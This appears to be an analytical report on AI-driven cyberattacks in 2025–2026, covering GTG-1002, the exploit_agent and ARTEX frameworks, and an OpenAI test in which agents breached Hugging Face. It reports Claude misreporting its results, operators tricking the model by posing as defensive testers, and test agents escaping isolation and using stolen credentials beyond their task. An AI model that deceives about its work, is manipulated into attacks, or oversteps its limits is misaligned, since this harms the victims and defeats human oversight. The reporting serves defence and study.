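- Take anything off the internet that does not need to be there. For the rest, install security updates within hours rather than days, and monitor it continuously. The NCSC suggests putting many of these systems behind a login service or a company's private network.
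- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside them.
- Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or a second login step (above all for administrators and remote access), tested backups, and practice in responding to incidents.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. It emphasises internet-facing systems, even though the models in Zero Energy did not have to get through the outer defences. The emphasis still makes sense, because if a model with a foothold can find its own way to the most sensitive systems, preventing that foothold matters more than before.

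The test shows that fast updates do not help against zero-days, and a model that does original research may find some. Against these attacks, a company depends on noticing the intruder and cutting off the affected machines, so monitoring and practised responses matter as much as updates.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so that lag would end between March and May 2027. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model once people have downloaded it, so the caveat about disabled safeguards would no longer be very reassuring.

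Attackers do not yet seem to be using AI in this way. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, a week before the Zero Energy results, the NCSC described a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses those attackers exploited were new.

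## GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of spies using Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it catches abusing AI. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

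Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described the detection to Congress that December. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), an automatic alarm led Anthropic's staff to the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, the staff investigated, banned accounts as they found them, and warned victims and authorities. Some accounts may therefore have kept working for part of that time.

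Graham gave several reasons for the attribution. The group used sophisticated methods to hide its traffic, its targets matched known Chinese interests, and its operators kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Office hours are weak evidence on their own, since they fit anyone in the same time zone and a careful group could fake them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had further evidence it could not share. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

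### Who decided what

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Surveying | Mapped networks and catalogued their services | Nothing during the survey, but they reviewed the findings |
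| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, then used them | Whether to go from surveying to breaking in |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use stolen credentials |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage of the attack | Nothing |

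In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. This puts GTG-1002 in the second of the four degrees of human involvement, where the AI acts between approval gates.

Human approval did not always come before the harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude surveyed the target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work before anyone approved the break-in. In another, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them. A person then approved what the group would take, but Claude had already accessed the victim's data.

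Anthropic's report is less clear about when Claude needed human approval to use stolen credentials. One passage describes people as only reviewing the credentials and approving access to particularly sensitive systems, which suggests that Claude could log in to less sensitive systems without approval.

The group may have kept these gates because it did not trust Claude's results, or because a spy agency wants to control which risks it takes. If the problem was trust, more reliable models would make the gates unnecessary. Graham's testimony supports this explanation, since he said the attack could not progress without a human operator at several points. But attackers also seem to want to make some decisions themselves for reasons other than reliability. In its September 2026 review of misuse, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and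 deciding how to profit from them, even though some operations had by then run for days with minimal supervision.

### Many targets over several days

Claude surveyed several organisations at once and kept its work on each separate. The group spread the work over many accounts, each running its own copy of the model on a small part of an attack. The group's agentic framework coordinated these parts and moved the operation to its next phase.

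Some of the work continued across sessions on several days, with the campaign's memory stored outside the model. According to MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign, this memory was on servers the group operated.

Banning the group's accounts cut it off from Claude but left it with its target lists, stolen passwords and notes on how far each attack had got. In principle, the group could have continued with new accounts or another company's model. Anthropic also saw signs that, once the group had the intelligence it wanted, it passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations. Warning the victims, who could change passwords and remove hidden accounts, was therefore at least as important as the bans.

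Later groups took this further. Anthropic's 2026 review describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. The group saved target lists, passwords, standing instructions and the state of each attack, so any session could pick up the campaign partway through. Each round of surveying added its findings to the saved record and widened the list of targets for the next. The group also had thirteen agents that collected public material, such as military documents, on a schedule. Some of its work continued while the operators were away.

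### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it has not published the calculation. The company has been inconsistent about what the figure is a percentage of. Its full report applies the figure to tactical work, while its summary applies it to the campaign. Graham described it to the House Committee on Homeland Security both as a share of the campaign's tasks and as a share of the work that previously required humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats it as a share of the effort involved in an intrusion.

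The full report gives times and lists of steps for two examples, which allow a rough check:

| | Breaking in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Human time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Human time as a share of Claude's | 1–17% | 1–17% |
| Claude's share of the listed steps | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The time ranges are wide because one end pairs the shortest human review with the longest AI run, and the other pairs the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs got longer reviews, human time would be only about 3 to 6 percent of Claude's, and Claude would account for roughly 95 to 97 percent of the total, more than Anthropic's estimate. In that case, the estimate must count something other than time or include human work outside these examples. Counting steps gives a result within Anthropic's range, but that may be a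 coincidence, since someone else could divide the same work into more or fewer steps.

Share of working time is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model can look less autonomous. Suppose Claude works for two hours and a person then reviews the work for five minutes. Claude's share of the time is 96 percent. If a faster model does the same job in half an hour and the review still takes five minutes, the model's share falls to 86 percent.

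Much of the human work also came before the attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human labour. Nobody has published how long it took. If it took 300 hours, that would be ten hours for each of 30 targets, more than Claude spent on either example. Across 3,000 targets, it would be six minutes each. The AI's share of the work therefore depends on how often the attackers reuse their software as well as on what the model can do.

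The percentage also does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools it used. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which already did thousands of operations without human help before language models existed. Claude's requests peaked at several per second, which shows that software was driving the model rather than a person typing. The rate does not show how closely people were watching, or how many of the requests needed any judgement.

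The labour saved is a more useful measure of what the attackers gained. Graham and Klein both estimate that the campaign involved about ten people's work, directed by one human operator. That would also be a saving of about 90 percent, though the estimate is Anthropic's own, is preliminary, and leaves out the people who built the framework.

None of these figures measures who was in control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to define and measure agents, recommends measuring autonomy by how much human involvement an agent requests. Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions per campaign is closer to that measure than its percentage estimate is.

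*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving agents, also grades autonomy by the authority a system exercised in the event, rather than by the percentage of work it did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based on the human oversight between the system's act and the people it harmed. GTG-1002 gets more than one grade on that scale. A person approved each break-in, so there was a human in the loop. When Claude searched a victim's database, nobody reviewed its actions first, and a person was at most monitoring them. A single percentage doesn't show this difference in oversight, which matters more to a victim than how much of the work fell under each grade.

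Counting decisions also has a weakness, because a careful review and a careless one count the same. Someone who spends two minutes reviewing four hours of Claude's work can do little more than read Claude's own summary.

### Invented results

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings in those summaries and occasionally made things up. Some of the credentials it reported did not work, and some "critical discoveries" were public information. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved.

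This is hard to reconcile with the short review times. If Claude reported 50 findings and a person spent six minutes checking each one, that would take five hours, not the 5 to 20 minutes in Anthropic's database example. The operators may have checked only the findings they cared about, or Anthropic may have left some of the checking out of its times.

An invented password fails as soon as the agent tries it. The agent has no such test for a claim that a document is secret or valuable, so a person who knows the subject has to judge it. Invented results were therefore probably a bigger problem when the group was choosing which data to keep than when it was moving through a network. Written records can make the problem worse, because a later session can't easily tell a false entry from a true one.

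In November 2025 Anthropic called this weakness an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it was describing attackers who had automated part of the checking. One group's software retested each reported way in before adding it to a report. Another attacker used agents to vet findings from different AI models, and GTG-10007 tested its exploits on its own lab copies of the target products. Such checks suit access and exploits, which either work or don't, but are less useful for judging what stolen data is worth.

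Mistakes can also reveal that an attacker is using AI. In October 2025, the security company Volexity concluded that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. In a file of standing instructions, the criminal told Claude how they liked to work and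 which targets to prioritise.

In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had still been directing the operations in the earlier case, whereas they intervened much less often in GTG-1002. Anthropic's August account of the earlier case makes the contrast less clear, because it said Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Klein said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

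The two cases seem to differ in when people took part. The August report describes Claude helping in real time during intrusions, which suggests that the criminal was present for much of the work but left many judgements to the model. GTG-1002's operators were absent for hours at a time and returned to make the decisions they had reserved for themselves. These included which data to take, a choice in which the criminal gave Claude more freedom.

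The case with closer human direction also seems to have reached more victims, 17 compared with a handful in the other. For this reason, Anthropic's 2026 review treats autonomy and harm as separate, and it notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it covers. Autonomy lets an attacker take on more targets at lower cost, but the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker finds and does with it.

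### Outside criticism

Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can look for on their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the November report had none. It also did not name the tools the group used. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had sped up beyond what standard tools could do.

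Klein replied in the same CyberScoop article that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations defend themselves, but it does not let anyone else verify Anthropic's account. Anthropic did publish indicators for several other groups in its September 2026 review. MITRE's catalogue entry draws on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm it. The day after publishing its report on the campaign, Anthropic corrected the summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

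Another complaint was that the attacks were nothing new. Beaumont said the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees, since Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally novel techniques. The disagreement is over whether it matters that an AI arranged the familiar steps. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but the AI's largely self-driven orchestration of them scary. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "advanced automation" rather than true autonomy, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient.

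Both have a point. Familiar protections still work against familiar techniques, however the attacker organises them, but it matters a great deal to the attacker whether an operation needs one person or ten. Mitrokotsa's comparison with scripts is harder to assess, because an agent's advantage over a script is that it can adapt, and Anthropic has not published enough to show how much Claude adapted. MITRE's catalogue could not settle this at the time either. Guru and colleagues note that the version they used had no category for an AI that runs a whole chain of attack steps.

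Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic does have an interest in the debate, and Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Meta, which develops open-weight models, had an interest too. But Anthropic is less likely to have invented the story because it had to admit that spies got past its own safeguards.

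Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could use private models and Anthropic was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group may have wanted attention. Graham's explanation was that Claude was the best tool for the job. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what other users could not. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time. But Anthropic's figure is a share of the work, not a success rate, and most of the attempted intrusions failed.

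Later evidence has weakened the doubts about capability the most. Researchers interviewed in late 2025 had found that agents could not yet do tasks with many steps without human input. In later tests by AISI, agents completed long attacks alone, although on simulated networks. These results make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, but they do not confirm its details. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several of these attackers used publicly available attack frameworks, so they did not have to build the part that Klein had called the hardest.

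## exploit_agent and ARTEX: attack frameworks found in use in 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without human involvement, which it had not seen before. The finding appears in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report that Google Threat Intelligence Group produces with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

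The attackers' software, exploit_agent, connects several agents to a number of language models, some commercial and others running on machines the attackers control. It monitors popular web applications for security updates. When an update comes out, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, identifies the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The operators of GTG-1002, by contrast, approved each break-in.

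### How a fix reveals a flaw

A security update, or patch, replaces faulty code with corrected code, so anyone who has both versions can compare them for differences that point to the flaw. Suppose the old version of a program shows an invoice to anyone who asks for it, and the new version first checks that the person asking is the customer. The added check shows what was missing. The comparison is not always this easy, because an update may change thousands of lines for unrelated reasons, but an attacker still has much less to search than the whole program.

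An n-day is a vulnerability that was publicly disclosed some number of days (n) ago. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because the material a model has to examine is limited.

People have long compared patches by hand, which took skill and time. Defenders therefore usually had a while to install an update, and attackers had little reason to target obscure software. Automation makes the work faster and cheaper, which weakens both protections.

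The sooner an exploit is ready, the more companies are still vulnerable to it. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program, and each week half of those still unprotected install the update. An exploit that is ready after two weeks would work against 250 companies. One that is ready after a day would work against about 906 (1,000 × 0.5^(1/7)). To cut that number to 250, half of the remaining companies would have to install the update every twelve hours. The NCSC's advice to update internet-facing systems within hours rather than days calls for about the same speed.

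Events in August and September 2026 show how short the gap between disclosure and attack can be. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers as zero-days. Riley reports that within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers and the company Huntress had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruder took control of the Windows network within minutes of gaining access. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes what seems to be the same campaign and attributes it to a suspected Russian speaker. A company that secured its server within three days of disclosure would have avoided this campaign, but not the earlier zero-day attacks.

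### The exposed server

Google's evidence for exploit_agent comes from a staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and prepare attacks. Its operators had left it open to the internet. Besides exploit_agent, it held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords, surveying internal networks and installing web shells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one script removed web shells left by rival attackers.

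A configuration file contained comments in Russian. One marks where the user should enter the access keys for the language models, "not in the chat", and reads like a note from an AI coding assistant to its user. If an assistant did write it, it probably used the operator's language from the conversation. Either way, the comments suggest a Russian speaker but are little evidence of who that person works for, and an attacker can plant foreign-language comments to mislead investigators. Google has not named a group or a state.

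Victim data suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operators may have picked these sites deliberately, or the sites may have used software that exploit_agent was monitoring.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the operation as running without a human at any stage, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The server held ordinary scripts for some of the later stages of an intrusion. The stolen data shows that the operators had real victims, but not whether exploit_agent or a person using the other tools broke into those systems. In the configuration file, exploit_agent is labeled a "pilot", so its operators may have regarded it as a trial.

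If exploit_agent worked as Google describes, it still went beyond GTG-1002 because nobody had to approve an attack before it began. People had decided in advance which kinds of software to watch and what to do when a flaw appeared, and the AI then ran unattended.

Google could examine exploit_agent only because its operators were careless. More careful groups may have similar software that no researcher has seen, so the date of this discovery does not reliably indicate when such attacks began.

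### ARTEX

ARTEX became known because its developer published it. It is a framework for penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into actions equally well whether or not the organisation has given permission.

The developer released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. By August, attackers were using it against real organisations, according to the FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). On 8 October the developer, whom the *Wall Street Journal* had identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, said that malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and then took the code down. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at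 ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states have used it.

ARTEX kept spreading after its developer took down the code, because other people had already copied and adapted it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports a later count of 8,427 consoles in data collected between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. The later count includes every console seen over almost six months, so it may not be comparable with the first and does not show that use grew fivefold in a few weeks. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers.

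The FBI lists victims in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

The harm in another case is less certain. Attackers compromised a supplier, which affected customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells backup services. The FBI first said that this had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer organisations. A later version of its warning, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces, describes only "attempted sign-ins" to them, and many or all of those attempts may have failed.

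ARTEX does not come with a language model, so each user connects one. On consoles that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. According to the FBI, this is because they are fairly capable, cheap and unlikely to refuse the work. Account bans like those Anthropic used against GTG-1002 don't affect an open-weight model running on the attackers' own machines, which limits what any single AI company can do. Bans can also fail for closed models. Google reported in May that attackers were using automated sign-ups and intermediaries to get anonymous access to the best models.

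Besides ARTEX, Markovic names CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, all open-source attack frameworks. Google saw one attacker use CAIRN against the US aerospace sector, and another use a customised PentAGI to look for vulnerabilities in a wide range of Asian organisations from late August to early October. It also found a group with links to China building its own framework, probably for espionage.

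CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). Greig also mentions recent breaches at several federal departments, but their timing alone is not evidence that AI was involved.

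The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It treats ARTEX as one example of a general shift towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. Both the FBI and CISA now use "super intelligence" for agents built on ordinary language models, not for an AI that outperforms people at everything.

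### Reports from Switzerland, Italy and Japan

In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the agency did not name the victims and that nobody knows who the attackers were. The agency mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of available tools but did not say that the attackers had used them.

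The agents' success in four of the five reported cases doesn't show how often they succeed overall. The victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If the same agents had tried 1,000 Swiss companies and entered four, the agency might have received the same reports. The agency's count also changed within days. In its first notice, it said the agents had succeeded in every case known at that point.

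Italy's incident response team described a larger wave the same week. In cases it observed directly, AI agents working in parallel broke into many systems within a few hours by combining software flaws, faulty settings and stolen passwords. This matches CISA's description of the frameworks, which use the same techniques as before against the same kinds of vulnerability but let attackers reach more organisations and try more attack paths in each.

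The best evidence on how much of the work attackers hand over comes from Japan. TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, examined three servers that different attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings:

| Operation | Part played by AI | Part played by people | Reported activity |
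|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 agents covered every stage from survey to final report | Ran the platform | Tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| 24-day campaign, August and September 2026 | Sped up planning and tool-building | Led the attack | Stole land and business records, Windows credentials and email data |
| Six or more campaigns, January to October 2026 | Helped write tools and scripts | An experienced operator did the rest | Targeted network equipment and servers in several countries |

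The most automated operation did less clear damage than the one led by a person. TrendAI found that CyberStrikeAI had carried out "validation activity" against the 19 organisations, which means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real. This does not confirm a break-in at each organisation. In the second operation, the person leading the attack certainly stole data. This matches what Anthropic found in its 2026 review.

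CyberStrikeAI automated work that a person would have had to repeat by hand for each target. Within a short period, it produced a report in the same format for every organisation, with an index of the evidence. An operator can use these reports to decide which organisations deserve closer attention, or sell the findings.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that the agents used standard tools to attack several kinds of system and left distinctive traces. Like the reports from CISA and TrendAI, theirs does not describe agents using a fundamentally new kind of attack.

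### Google's May and September reports

Google's earlier reports from 2026 show attackers moving quickly from asking models for help to letting them act. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers mostly used language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, but some were already going further. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used two agentic tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool kept a lasting record of the systems it had found and used that record to choose its next step. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sent a description of the victim's screen to a Google model and carried out the taps and swipes that the model returned.

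The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes someone developed with AI. Several criminals had planned to use it against many organisations at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the planned attacks.

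Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. There is good evidence that AI helped write it, because the code had an unusual number of explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score, which are typical of language models. These signs are weaker evidence that AI helped find the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

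Part of Google's evidence that AI discovered the flaw is the type of flaw. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the program's login rules. Traditional automated testing looks for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so it often misses logic errors like this. Language models are better at finding them because they can infer what a developer meant the code to do. This makes AI discovery plausible, but human researchers find logic errors too.

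The September report describes a faster operation, from the second quarter of the year. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The two press accounts differ on what the six hours cover. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the initial break-in and attributes that to the agents too, whereas CyberInsider counts only building and launching the theft.

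Even on the narrower reading, the attacker saved a lot of time. Much of the human work behind GTG-1002 went into building its framework before the attacks began. In this case, the attacker combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of ready-made instructions for agents, and the agents built what the operation needed as it ran. A person still started it, which may be why Google did not count it as a fully autonomous pipeline.

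### How much of the rise in zero-days is due to AI?

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly average had been 11 earlier in the year and 8 in 2025, according to Otto. SecurityWeek reports that Google counted 90 in all of 2025, or 7.5 a month, which agrees with Otto's figure for that year.

The rise is probably more than chance. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But they are not independent, because attackers often need several flaws for one attack. The PaperCut attackers, for example, combined two. A single busy group can therefore raise a month's total, and one month is not enough to show that the average has risen.

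Attackers also share exploits or buy them from the same source. Faris (2026), in *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2*, reports that three Chinese groups used the same chain of three zero-day vulnerabilities in Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows, the third group on 3 and 4 September. Sharing or a common supplier is enough to explain why all three groups had the chain, whether or not AI helped anyone find the flaws.

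Another possible cause is that everyone is finding more vulnerabilities. Markovic reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, about the same growth as the rise from 11 zero-days to 22. AI may well be behind part of this, since defenders also use it to look for flaws, as Google does with its agent Big Sleep. Better detection would also raise the count, because a zero-day is counted only after somebody has caught attackers using it.

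AI has probably contributed to the rise, and the exploit in the May report shows one way it could. But nobody can calculate AI's share from the published totals without knowing how attackers found each of the 22 flaws, and attackers seldom leave evidence of that.

Because exploit_agent works from published fixes, the zero-day count also excludes the vulnerabilities it exploits. If attackers find these n-days more efficient, as Google suspects, AI could cause far more intrusions without raising the count. The time between a fix and the first attack is a better measure of that threat.

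### Known flaws, broken exploits and noisy traces

The attacks reported so far are mostly simple. The NCSC has seen attackers use AI to exploit old weaknesses, including passwords left in shared code and systems with a default login or none. TrendAI compares the work to "looking for unlocked doors". This is far less sophisticated than the original research that AISI saw GPT-6.2 Astra do in Zero Energy. Attackers may not have access to such a model without its safeguards, but they may not need one, because a cheap model that can check thousands of systems for known mistakes will find some that are open.

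Many AI-written exploits also fail. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to spend time finding out which ones are real, because an attacker needs only one that works.

At least one attack through these flaws succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that intruders broke into a European government body and accessed scrambled passwords and two-factor authentication secrets. There were signs that they had used AI agents.

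Agents are also easy to notice. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The FBI describes agents that change a failed request and resend it almost at once, and that use new passwords as soon as they find them. Italy's response team adds that any single action can look like normal use of a system, so defenders have to watch the rate, source and order of requests, and how much data moves. This monitoring can catch an agent by its speed, but a slower one would be harder to spot, and Google expects stealth to improve along with the models.

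A security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop an intruder who gains privileged access within three hours, even if the alerts are clear. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the decisions afterwards. Usually, a person approves such defensive actions first. A false alarm could temporarily lock employees out of their accounts, but that is easier to undo than the theft of a customer database.

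Many of these accounts come from companies that sell security products or services, including Google, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro, Huntress and Volexity. These companies benefit if customers think the threat is new and growing, and Unit 42's report lists the relevant Palo Alto Networks products at the top. But Google and Trend Micro also published findings that make the attacks look less impressive, including broken exploits and systems left unsecured. Government agencies in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Italy have reported their own cases, which is stronger evidence that the attacks are real. The agencies are less independent on the details, because the FBI took several of its figures on ARTEX from outside researchers.

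## The Hugging Face breach: an intrusion that no human ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to hack practice targets in a test of cyber ability, and nobody there knew they were attacking Hugging Face. The attackers who ran exploit_agent and ARTEX had set their software to attack somebody, but here the AI picked a target that no human had chosen, which is the last of the four degrees of human involvement. OpenAI's technical report calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

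### From May to July

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flawed program and asks it to write an exploit that retrieves a flag. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure its models' maximum capability. Two models took part in the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The second was GPT-5.6 Sol.

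On 8 July, agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the public internet. The main events before and after that were:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in training looks for a missing file on Hugging Face, using someone else's access token |
| 26 May | Other agents in training use exposed tokens to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face |
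| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity in an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes its cyber tests |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
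| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alarm about its own systems and finds the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agent on 13 May was allowed to use the internet, so it did not have to break out to get access. It guessed that its missing file might have come from Hugging Face and tried a token that someone had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May led to the July breach, but agents were already trying other people's credentials on Hugging Face two months before it.

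About 700 agents took part in the breach, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported in August. Early accounts had mentioned only one or two. The figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

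### How the two companies noticed

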